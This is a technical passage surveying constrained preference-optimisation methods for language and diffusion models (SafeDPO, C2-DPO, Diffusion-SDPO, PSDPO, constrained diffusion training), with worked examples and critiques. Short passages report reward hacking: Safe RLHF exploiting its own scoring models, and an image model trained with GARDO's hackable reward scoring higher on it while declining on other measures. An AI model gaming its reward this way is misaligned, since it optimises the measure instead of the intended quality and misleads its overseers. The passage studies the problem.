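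Kim and colleagues also conclude that the margin cannot replace the reordering. Their results support this clearly for helpfulness labels but less clearly for harmlessness labels. DPO trained on harmlessness labels with a margin of 10 reached 93.9% safe answers and a helpfulness of 3.4, not far from SafeDPO on either measure.

SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, fully or in part, while Safe RLHF and the two SACPO models refused between 1.2% and 3.2%. Those three models gave safe answers to about 85% of the harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to the strict constraint. The large margin is another possible cause, and the comparison does not separate the two.

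Human ratings support the safety result. Five annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model. They rated about half of each trained model's answers helpful, compared with 86.8% of the starting model's. They were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a useful answer to a harmful request counted as helpful.

Another advantage of training without scoring models is that the trained model cannot learn to exploit them. When Kim and colleagues evaluated both methods with scoring models nearly identical to those used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. Safe RLHF lost this lead when they used other scoring models.

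### When both answers lose probability

SafeDPO controls which answer is preferred in each pair, but the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log ratios. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, which shifts probability to answers outside the dataset that no one has labelled as safe or unsafe.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, offer an explanation. They change the regularised problem so that the KL penalty covers only the set S of answers that appear in the dataset for a given prompt:

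$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Let ν be the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero for an answer in S gives

$$\rho(y) = \frac{r(x,y)-\nu}{\beta} - 1.$$

The difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios is therefore their reward difference divided by β, as in the original problem, so the DPO loss is the same. But answers outside S have no penalty, so at the optimum ν is at least as large as the highest reward among them. If some unseen answer has a reward as high as y's, then ρ(y) is at most −1, and y keeps at most 37% of its original probability, whether it is a winner or a loser.

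Suppose the dataset in the running example contains only B and C. With β = 1, the solution gives B a probability of 0.045 and C 0.017, down from 0.333 each. The probability of the harmful answer A, which no annotator has seen, rises to 0.938. The gap between the log ratios of B and C is exactly 1, so the DPO loss is as low as it is for the ordinary tilted distribution.

The result shows what the DPO loss permits, but it does not prove that training will produce that outcome, because the same loss can also be derived from the problem with the full KL penalty. Asadi and colleagues found that a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference in practice, even on answers outside the dataset. They also observed that the sum of the two log ratios fell sharply during training.

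*Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a different explanation. The slope of log π is 1/π, so the loss is more sensitive to whichever answer is less likely. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.02, a small decrease in the rejected answer's probability changes the loss ten times as much as an equal increase in the preferred answer's, so the rejected answer can dominate training.

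C2-DPO limits the fall by tying the two probabilities together. One version requires the log ratios to sum to zero, and the other requires the pair's total probability to stay the same:

$$\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l)=0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l).$$

In the example with only B and C in the dataset, the first version gives B a probability of 0.550, C 0.202 and A 0.248. The second gives B 0.487, C 0.179 and A 0.333, which leaves A's probability unchanged. Neither version uses any information about A, so the constraint would limit A's probability in the same way if A were an excellent answer instead of a harmful one.

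The algorithm adds a penalty to the DPO loss, which for the first version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\rho(y_w)+\rho(y_l))^2\big], \qquad \kappa = 2\times10^{-4}.$$

The weight κ is fixed, and the penalty allows violations. The penalty adds only 0.02 to the loss when the log ratios sum to −10, but 2 when they sum to −100. Asadi and colleagues write the weight as λ, although it is not a Lagrange multiplier. If each answer appears in only one pair and its log ratio can move freely, the true multiplier of the first constraint is zero. This is because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios and the constraint sets only their sum, so the constraint can be met without changing the loss.

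Asadi and colleagues tested C2-DPO on Zephyr-7B with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, all four variants beat DPO on average over ten random seeds, and those based on log ratios did best. C2-DPO also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model and a summarisation task. These experiments measured general quality, so they do not show whether constraining the probabilities makes a model safer.

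### Requiring the winner to be more likely

Even when the winner gains on the loser, it may remain the less likely of the two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study this case. Write δ for the log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser, and Δr for the difference in their rewards. The tilted distribution satisfies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

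If the reference model favours the loser strongly enough, δ remains negative after alignment. For example, suppose the reference model gives the winner a probability of 5% and the loser 50%, so δ_ref = −2.303. With Δr = 1 and β = 1, the best model has δ = −1.303 and still gives the loser 3.7 times the winner's probability.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if δ is positive for every pair at the RLHF optimum. Otherwise, they argue, DPO merely improves on the reference model and can settle where δ has risen but is still negative. They add that the gradient weakens as DPO approaches this region, which makes the region hard to leave.

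The equivalence claim is too strong, because the algebra behind DPO does not depend on the sign of δ. In the example, if annotators choose the winner 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at δ = −1.303, which is also the RLHF optimum. The two methods do differ when each pair has a single label, because DPO then widens the gap without limit, but this happens whatever the sign of δ. The problem Yang and colleagues identified, that a KL penalty can preserve a bad ranking, applies to both DPO and RLHF.

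A negative δ doesn't always mean the ranking is bad, either. If the winner is 30 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of 0.5, the extra tokens alone lower its log-probability by about 21. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 1 raises δ by only 10, so δ can still be negative.

For developers who do want the winner to be more likely, Yang and colleagues add a constraint for every pair:

$$\delta_\pi(x,y_w,y_l) \ge \gamma.$$

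The margin γ is positive. The constraint contains the trained model's probabilities, so it is a constraint in the usual sense and has a multiplier λᵢ for each pair i. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero for the winner and the loser, then subtracting, gives

$$\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\text{ref}}) = \Delta r + \lambda_i\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

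If the ordinary optimum already meets the margin, λᵢ is zero. Otherwise λᵢ is just large enough to make δ equal to γ. In both cases, the whole term with the multiplier equals

$$\beta\max\!\Big(0,\;\gamma-\delta_{\text{ref}}-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\Big).$$

Training can therefore use this expression without ever computing λᵢ. The reward difference is unknown, so Yang and colleagues set it to zero, which gives the largest possible correction. They also replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Leaving the smoothing aside, the loss for a pair is

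$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\text{ref}})-\beta\max(0,\gamma-\delta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

With γ = 0.5 in the example, the constraint requires δ = 0.5, but the loss is lowest at δ = 1.5 because the caution about Δr moves the minimum up by Δr/β. At β = 0.1, this overshoot would be 10.

When δ_ref is below γ, the reference terms cancel and the loss becomes −log σ(β(δ_θ − γ)). The loss then does nothing to keep the trained model close to the reference on exactly the pairs where the reference model's ranking differs from the annotators'.

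Noisy labels cause another difficulty. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, no model can satisfy both constraints. The derivation assumes that the labelled winner always has the higher reward, but under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 still loses 27% of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also have a softer method, CPO, which adds γ times the average of δ to the objective, where γ is a fixed weight, so there is no multiplier to find. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, a method with no reference model. The 90% intervals of CPO and SimPO overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of open-ended requests, the length-adjusted win rates were 26.6% for CPO, 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. These results are for the fixed-weight version, so they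 do not test the multipliers for individual pairs.

### Protecting the winner's denoising error

In a diffusion model, a rising denoising error is the counterpart of a falling probability. As the last section noted, the Diffusion-DPO loss can fall while the winner's error rises. In that section's example, the trained model had errors of 0.09 and 0.14 on the two images. Errors of 0.15 and 0.20 would give the same loss, although both are worse than the reference model's error of 0.12 on each image.

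*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this from training the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap between the two errors grew as intended, but both errors tended to rise and image quality could deteriorate. Training widened the gap by making the model worse at the rejected images, which also made it worse at the preferred ones.

Their remedy is to shrink the loser's part of each update. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the winner's and loser's denoising errors with respect to the network's weights θ. An update with step size η that lowers the first error and raises the second, with the loser's part scaled by a factor s, is

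$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_w - s\,g_l).$$

For a small step, the change in the winner's error is its gradient times the change in the weights:

$$g_w\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2 - s\;g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

The winner's error does not rise as long as the bracket is not negative. If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, any s ≥ 0 will do, because raising the loser's error does not raise the winner's. If it is positive, the condition is

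$$s \;\le\; \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}.$$

For example, a network with two weights might have g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). At s = 1 the update is η(1, 1), which raises the winner's error by η and the loser's by 3η. The gap between the errors grows, so the preference loss falls even though the winner has become worse. At the limit, s = 1/2, the update is η(0, 0.5), which leaves the winner's error unchanged and raises the loser's by 0.5η.

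Computing both gradients over all the weights of a large network would be too expensive. Fu and colleagues replace them with gradients with respect to the network's output, which are simply the errors in the predicted noise, e_w and e_l:

$$s = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|e_w\|^2}{e_w\cdot e_l}.$$

The slack μ, between 0 and 1, reduces the factor to allow for the approximation. The factor can exceed 1 or be negative, so an implementation also needs a rule for those cases.

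The winner's error is guaranteed not to rise when the gradients are exact. With the approximation, this holds only if μ is large enough for the given pair, which a fixed μ cannot ensure. The guarantee also covers only one small gradient step on one pair at one noise level, so an update that does not raise the error on one winner can still raise it on another.

Fu and colleagues write the scaling factor as λ, but it is not a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm recomputes it for each pair and carries nothing over to the next step. A multiplier appears if one instead looks for the update closest to the DPO update that does not raise the winner's error. The solution adds a multiple of −g_w to the DPO update and leaves the loser's part unchanged. In the example with two weights, the multiplier is 1 and the update is η(0, 1), which raises the loser's error by η instead of 0.5η. This stronger push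 against the loser may not improve the images, since pushing too hard was the original problem.

Fu and colleagues tested the safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL and Ovis-U1, which also edits images. It can be added to several existing preference methods, and they report that it consistently improved automatic scores for human preference, aesthetics and match to the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it kept the winner's error under control while the gap continued to grow. None of the experiments limits a separate quantity such as harm.

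### Giving less weight to conflicting pairs

A video can obey the laws of physics and still not match its prompt. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* gives the example of a pair of videos for a prompt about a lemon slice sinking in water, where the one with the better motion shows a whole lemon. The paper's method, PSDPO, is meant to teach a model the motion from such pairs without teaching it to ignore the prompt.

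The training data consist of 10,000 pairs of videos from a fine-tuned version of Wan-1.3B, a text-to-video model. An automatic judge picks the more physically plausible video in each pair, and it agreed with people on 75.5% of the pairs they checked. A second model, ViCLIP, gives each video a score S for how well it matches the prompt. In 51.5% of the pairs, the video the judge picked has the lower S, and these are the conflicting pairs mentioned in the last section.

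If the two judgements were unrelated, about 50% of pairs would conflict by chance. The observed share, 51.5% of 10,000 pairs, is a real but small departure from that. Adjusting for the judge's mistakes raises it only to about 53%, if those mistakes are unrelated to S. Most of the conflicting pairs are therefore what two independent scores would produce, although the paper presents the share as a sign of a systematic conflict between physics and meaning.

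PSDPO starts from a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad S(y_w,x)\ge S(y_l,x)\ \text{ for every pair.}$$

Both videos in a pair already exist, so the constraint does not depend on the model's parameters θ, and training cannot change whether a pair satisfies it. If even one pair violates it, the problem has no solution. The multiplier on that pair would grow forever without affecting the model, because its term in the Lagrangian has zero gradient with respect to θ. The constraint can therefore only serve as a rule for selecting data. A limit on the average S of the videos that the trained model generates would depend on θ and have an ordinary multiplier.

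Discarding every conflicting pair would lose more than half of the data, and the physical labels on those pairs may still be useful. PSDPO therefore multiplies the loss of each pair by a weight that depends on the difference ΔS = S(y_w, x) − S(y_l, x):

$$W(\Delta S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta S\ge 0,\\ e^{\Delta S/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta S<0.\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.02, the value used in the final method, a pair with ΔS = −0.01 has a weight of 0.61 and a pair with ΔS = −0.1 has a weight of 0.007. As τ approaches zero, the method discards all conflicting pairs. As τ grows, it approaches ordinary DPO.

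If G is the largest possible gradient of the loss on a single pair, the conflicting pairs contribute a gradient of at most G times their average weight. To reduce their influence further, PSDPO trains in two stages. The first 1,000 steps use only the pairs without a conflict, and the remaining 2,000 use all pairs with their weights. This reduces the bound on the total contribution of conflicting pairs by a third. Discarding all the conflicting pairs would reduce the bound to zero, but reducing it is not necessarily better, because the bound limits useful lessons about physics as well as harmful drift.

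The table gives results on VBench, a benchmark for generated video, and physical plausibility scores from 1 to 5 on VideoPhy-2. The last three models all start from the fine-tuned one.

| Model | VBench semantics | VBench quality | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-1.3B | 76.65 | 85.23 | 3.675 |
| Fine-tuned on real videos | 77.51 | 84.25 | 3.743 |
| DPO | 77.01 | 84.23 | 3.755 |
| Weights, one stage | 77.08 | 85.35 | 3.766 |
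| Weights, two stages | 78.25 | 85.60 | 3.775 |

DPO lowers the semantic score by 0.50 compared with fine-tuning. The weights recover only 0.07, so a model trained with them still matches prompts less well than one with no preference training. Adding the first stage raises the score by a further 1.17. Nearly all of the semantic gain over DPO therefore appears when the first stage is added, although the weights account for most of the gain in video quality.

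Results at other settings of τ make even this comparison uncertain. The semantic score falls to 76.22 at τ = 0.05 and 73.61 at τ = 0.10, both below DPO's 77.01. These scores should lie between those of filtering and ordinary DPO, because τ moves the method gradually from one to the other. Either the effect of the weights is more complicated than the theory suggests, or results vary by several points between training runs. If they vary that much, a difference of 1.17 could also be chance.

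If the gain from staging is real, it probably comes from the choice of pairs. In the first stage, the winner of every pair is at least as good as the loser on both physics and the match to the prompt, so DPO trains the model on both qualities at once. Training on the non-conflicting pairs for all 3,000 steps would test this explanation, as would running the two stages without the weights. If the first experiment did as well as PSDPO, filtering alone would be enough.

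## How are multipliers trained together with a diffusion model?

A multiplier can control the average score of newly generated images because training changes that average, whereas it cannot change the labels on a fixed set of pairs. In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) fine-tune image generators with constraints on such averages. They look for the model that stays closest to a pretrained one while its images reach a minimum average on each of several rewards.

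The method uses reward functions rather than training directly on preference pairs, so in this respect it resembles Safe RLHF more than DPO. Some of the rewards, such as PickScore and HPS, come from networks that other researchers had trained on people's choices between images. Others are simple formulas for properties such as colour saturation.

### The closest model that meets every minimum

Write r_i for the i-th reward and b_i for its required average. For a single prompt, the problem is

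$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i(y)] \ge b_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

This is the usual constrained problem with β = 1, no separate reward to maximise, and costs −r_i that may not exceed −b_i. Raising a reward above its minimum b_i therefore does not improve the objective.

The Lagrangian has one multiplier for each reward:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i(y)] - b_i\big).$$

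For fixed multipliers, the minimiser is again a tilted distribution:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_i\lambda_i r_i(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\sum_i\lambda_i r_i(y)}\big].$$

The same algebra as for a single reward turns the Lagrangian into

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) - \log Z(\lambda) + \lambda^\top b.$$

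The first term is zero at the minimum, so the dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = -\log Z(\lambda) + \lambda^\top b.$$

Because the original problem is a minimisation, D is a lower bound, and the best multipliers maximise it. Its slope in λ_i is b_i minus the average reward, so gradient ascent gives

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(b_i-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_i(y)])\big).$$

As usual, a violation raises the multiplier and slack lowers it.

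The preprint of Khalafi and colleagues has errors in both formulas. It leaves λᵀb out of the dual function, an omission that is correct only if every threshold is 0, and it reverses the sign in the update. In the running example, answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model's average reward is 1. If the minimum average is 1.5, the best multiplier is 0.834, which gives the answers probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. From λ = 1 with a step size of 1, the correct update gives 0.925, then 0.882, and approaches 0.834. The printed update gives 1.075, then 1.181, and keeps growing. From λ = 0, the printed update leaves λ at 0, so the reward never improves. In the paper's experiments, the multipliers fall to zero on constraints that the model easily meets, as they would under the correct update, so the sign error is probably in the text, not the code.

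### Path KL and endpoint KL

The KL divergence in this problem compares finished images, whose likelihoods a diffusion model cannot easily compute. Khalafi and colleagues therefore replace this endpoint KL with the path KL, which compares whole denoising trajectories.

Write g_θ for the trained model's score function and g_ref for the reference model's. One step of the sampler has the form

$$y_{t-1} = a_t\,y_t + k_t\,g_\theta(y_t,t) + \sqrt{v_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

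where a_t and k_t are fixed numbers and v_t is the variance of the fresh noise. From the same noisy image, the two models' next steps are Gaussians with the same variance and with means that differ by k_t(g_θ − g_ref). The KL divergence between such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{k_t^2}{2v_t}\,\big\|g_\theta(y_t,t)-g_{\text{ref}}(y_t,t)\big\|^2\right].$$

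The preprint's lemma leaves out the factor k_t², although its proof includes it.

The division by v_t makes the formula useless for a deterministic sampler. Suppose the two means differ by 0.1 in one step. If the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the step contributes 0.125. At a standard deviation of 0.02 it contributes 12.5, and with no noise the contribution is infinite. Two deterministic samplers that start from the same noise follow different curves, and each gives the other's curve zero probability. Flow models usually sample without randomness, so they would need a noisy sampler to use the formula.

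The path KL can be large even when the images do not differ. For example, suppose a reference model's outputs form a round cloud of points in two dimensions, and a second sampler also rotates every point around the centre as it removes noise. Both produce the same cloud, so the endpoint KL is zero, but the path KL is positive because the paths differ. The path penalty can therefore discourage changes to a model that would not affect its images.

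Khalafi and colleagues also derive a formula for the endpoint KL. If two distributions of clean images receive more and more noise, both end up as pure noise and the KL divergence between them shrinks to zero. The rate at which it shrinks depends on the squared difference between their score functions, so adding up the decreases recovers the original divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{endpoint}} \approx \sum_{t}w_t\;\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big\|g_\theta(y_t,t)-g_{\text{ref}}(y_t,t)\big\|^2\Big].$$

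For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1 have a KL divergence of 0.5. After adding Gaussian noise of variance v to both, the divergence is 1/(2(1 + v)), and the two score functions differ by 1/(1 + v) everywhere. As v increases from 0 to infinity, the divergence falls at a rate equal to half the square of that difference, for a total fall of 0.5.

The weights w_t depend only on the noise schedule, so the formula also works for a deterministic sampler. The error from using a finite number of steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T under smoothness conditions.

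However, both functions must be score functions, meaning gradients of the log-density of some noised distribution. The rotating sampler doesn't meet this requirement, because no density has a gradient that circles around a point. The formula would give it a positive endpoint KL when the correct value is zero.

In alignment, gradient steps on the reward do not ensure that the network remains a true score function. Ordinary denoising training would restore that property, but it needs samples from the tilted distribution. Such sampling would be practical with score functions at intermediate noise levels, but the reward evaluates only finished images and does not supply them. When several pretrained models are combined, their score functions are available at every noise level. Khalafi and colleagues therefore use the path KL for alignment and the endpoint KL for combining models.

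### Strong duality over paths

Strong duality holds over the set of all path distributions for the same reasons as for language models, provided some model exceeds every minimum. Khalafi and colleagues extend the result to diffusion models by assuming the network can represent any path distribution. They call this assumption mild because modern networks have so many parameters.

A large network is not enough to satisfy the assumption, because every step of the sampler is a Gaussian with one peak and a fixed variance. Weighting the paths by reward can require a step with two peaks, which no score function can produce. Smaller steps reduce the mismatch, but the alignment experiments use only 15 steps. A duality gap is therefore possible, similar to the one that Zhang and colleagues bound for language models.

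The starting noise can also keep the finished images from following the tilted distribution exactly. Weighting whole paths by reward would make starting noises that lead to better images more common, but the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian. Fixing that distribution leaves the problem convex, so it does not create a duality gap by itself.

### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

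The training algorithm alternates between several gradient steps on the Lagrangian and one update of the multipliers. Khalafi and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original network unchanged. They built on AlignProp, which passes the gradient of a reward back through the denoising steps, so the rewards must be differentiable. This excludes a person's verdict or a simple count of objects. The restriction comes from AlignProp, not the constraints, and the paper's appendix gives a reinforcement-learning gradient that needs only the value of each reward.

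Learning the multipliers takes little extra time, because fine-tuning already generates and scores the images that the updates need. One experiment took 33 minutes with or without constraints, and another took 64 minutes with them and 60 without. C-DPO has to generate images specifically for the updates, because the rest of its training does not generate any.

However, the averages are noisy. For a reward with a standard deviation of 1, the mean over a batch of 64 images has a standard error of 0.125. In the experiment with the most rewards, a moving average over past batches smoothed the updates.

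The rewards have very different scales, so Khalafi and colleagues subtract the pretrained model's mean from each and divide by its standard deviation. A threshold of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation better than the pretrained average. The paper describes this as a 50% improvement, but the change in the original units varies widely:

| Reward | Pretrained mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Required average |
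|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS (human preference) | 5.24 | 3.54 | 0.5 | 7.01 |
| HPS (human preference) | 0.267 | 0.0057 | 0.5 | 0.270 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 21.15 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 21.48 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.15 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 5.37 |
| Saturation (lower is better) | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| Local contrast (lower is better) | 0.0086 | 0.0032 | 0.25 | 0.0078 |

The required average MPS score is 34% above the pretrained model's mean, but the required average HPS score is only about 1% above the corresponding mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of half a standard deviation over the pretrained mean means that the average aligned image scores higher than 69% of the pretrained model's images.

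In the first experiment, Khalafi and colleagues added rewards for low saturation and low local contrast, because training on MPS alone tends to produce oversaturated images with harsh textures. With a fixed weight of 0.2 on each of the three rewards, the model overfitted to the two added ones and its MPS score fell. The constrained model came close to meeting the minimums set for all three rewards.

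The second experiment required MPS, HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic score to each improve by half a standard deviation. Training with equal weights raised some rewards far more than others and neglected HPS. The constrained model raised every reward to about its required minimum and stayed closer to the pretrained model. Part of that closeness comes from the objective itself, since a fixed weight keeps rewarding improvement past the minimum and a constraint does not.

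Both comparisons use a single set of equal weights, so they do not show that constraints beat carefully tuned weights. The training prompts were the names of 45 animals and the test prompts were the names of six others, which is a narrow test for a general image generator.

The appendix reports what happened as the minimums for contrast and saturation increased. A positive shortfall means that the model missed the minimum.

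| Main reward | Minimum for both | Contrast shortfall | Contrast λ | Saturation shortfall | Saturation λ | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 0.25 | −0.245 | 0.282 | −0.126 | 0.081 | 0.177 |
| MPS | 0.5 | −0.985 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.296 |
| MPS | 1 | −0.381 | 0 | 0.052 | 1.195 | 0.332 |
| PickScore | 0.25 | −0.684 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.014 | 0.136 |
| PickScore | 0.5 | −1.011 | 0 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.109 |
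| PickScore | 1 | 0.661 | 0.192 | 0.062 | 1.020 | 0.293 |

The large multipliers on saturation at a minimum of 1 show that it is the demanding constraint, so relaxing it slightly should reduce the KL the most. Khalafi and colleagues say that the model typically meets thresholds up to 1 with minimal violation. Eleven of the twelve results fit this description, but in the last row contrast misses its minimum by 0.661, about two-thirds of the required improvement.

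Training also appears to have ended before the multipliers settled. With MPS and a minimum of 0.25, contrast keeps a multiplier of 0.282 even though the model comfortably exceeds the minimum. With PickScore, the KL falls from 0.136 to 0.109 as the minimum rises from 0.25 to 0.5. A stricter minimum cannot reduce the smallest possible KL, so at least one of those two models is not optimal.

### Combining several pretrained models

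Multipliers can also set the weights when an engineer merges several models into one. Let π₁, …, π_m be pretrained models, each good at something different. Khalafi and colleagues look for the model whose largest KL divergence to any of them is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi,\,u}\; u \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)\le u \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The multipliers must sum to 1, because otherwise changing u could lower the Lagrangian without limit. The best model for given multipliers is then a weighted product:

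$$\pi_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y)^{\lambda_1}\cdots\pi_m(y)^{\lambda_m}.$$

An image is likely under the product only if every model with substantial weight gives it a reasonable probability. Each update adds to λ_i in proportion to the KL divergence from the current product to model i, then projects the multipliers so that they sum to 1, which gives more weight to the model farthest from the product.

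Suppose three models sample from bell curves with variance 1 and means 0, 1 and 5. Any weighted product is again a bell curve with variance 1, and its KL divergence to each model is half the squared distance between their means. Equal weights put the mean at 2, with divergences of 2, 0.5 and 4.5, because the first two models hold two-thirds of the weight. The constrained solution has its mean at 2.5, with divergences of 3.125, 1.125 and 3.125. Its multipliers are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, with zero for the middle model because it is never the most distant.

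Computing these divergences for image models requires the product's score function at every noise level. The exact method samples from the product with a slow Monte Carlo procedure and trains a network on the samples. Khalafi and colleagues did this only for two-dimensional data. For images, they skipped the training and used the weighted sum of the models' score functions instead.

This shortcut is inexact because multiplying distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. For example, the equal-weight product of bell curves with variances 1 and 4 has a variance of 1.6, which rises to 2.6 after adding noise of variance 1. If the noise is added first, the equally weighted sum of the score functions is the score of a bell curve with a variance of 2.86. The endpoint formula is therefore only approximate in the image experiments.

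Khalafi and colleagues combined five versions of Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on one reward. They scaled each reward so that the pretrained model scored 0% and the specialised version 100%. Combining the versions with equal weights lowered some rewards by up to 30%. The learned weights evened out the KL divergences and improved all the rewards. Learning these weights took five updates and nine minutes. The constraint does not guarantee such an improvement, because it limits the distance to each model, not the loss of reward.

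Another experiment combined copies of one model with different prompts, such as "a lemon" and "a dandelion", so that the image would show both. Each image was scored against each of its prompts with CLIP, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. Across 50 sets of three prompts, the lowest of the three prompts' scores averaged 22.45 with learned weights, 22.18 with equal weights and 21.52 when a single prompt named all three things. A similar test with sound gave 1.92, 1.57 and 0.82 on a corresponding audio measure, so learned weights helped more there.

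The two kinds of constraint can be used together. In a small test, a model stayed about equally close to the pretrained version and to one fine-tuned for aesthetics, with KL divergences of 0.101 and 0.097, and missed a saturation requirement by less than 10%.

### Constraints measured by denoising errors

The same group had earlier put the KL divergence the other way round. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, start from a main dataset with distribution q and further datasets with distributions q₁, …, q_m. They solve

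$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,\pi)\le b_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Again, the divergences are between distributions over whole paths. The forward KL used here averages over the data instead of the model's outputs. Up to constants and a choice of weights, it equals the average denoising error on the dataset. A multiplier update therefore needs only noised training images and the network's predictions for them, with no new samples or reward model.

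The solution is also different. The trained model enters the Lagrangian only through averages of −log π over the datasets, with weight 1 on q and λ_i on each q_i. Together they equal 1 + Σλ_i times the average of −log π over the mixture

$$q_\lambda = \frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i q_i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

The average is smallest when π equals that mixture. A mixture contains images from any of the datasets, whereas a product favours images common to all the models.

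For example, suppose 10% of a dataset shows a minority group, and q₁ is the distribution of those images. If the model reproduces that group faithfully, KL(q₁‖π) is −log of the group's share in the model's output. Limiting this KL to 1.204 therefore requires a share of at least 30%. The multiplier is 0.286, since (0.1 + 0.286)/1.286 = 0.3.

Khalafi and colleagues tested the method on unbalanced datasets and on adding a new class to a trained model. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. Lower scores are better.

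| Task | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, with few examples of 4, 5 and 7 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Celeb-A faces, 42% male | 19.6 | 11.6 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, three with few examples | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Learning the digit 9 without forgetting the others | 45.9 | 25.2 |

The constrained models also generated the rare classes more often. FID depends on both class balance and image quality, so the lower scores do not measure either one separately.

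The 2024 paper analyses the limits of the network more fully than the 2025 alignment theorem. Its bound on the distance between the trained model and the ideal mixture has terms for the number of denoising steps, the error in the learned score function and the network's ability to imitate other score functions. The bound assumes that the constraints are not redundant and that some model satisfies them all strictly.

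However, a limit on denoising error cannot replace a limit on average harm. In the minority-group example, the constraint reserves 30% of the output for one kind of image but doesn't restrict the other 70%. The same research group's 2026 work on unlearning, which aims to stop a model from generating unwanted content, uses constraints on likelihood.

### Faults that no reward measures

A constraint on saturation works because someone noticed that MPS favours saturated images and wrote a formula to measure saturation. A fault that nobody has measured has no constraint and therefore no multiplier. Khalafi and colleagues evaluate their aligned models using the training rewards, the KL divergence and sample images, so their scores could improve while some other quality declines.

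This is reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward hackable if a model that maximises it can be worse than the reference model by the true standard. The paper demonstrates the problem with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One of the rewards it uses is GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The table shows results after 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. HPSv3 is a preference model that was not used in training, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

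| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
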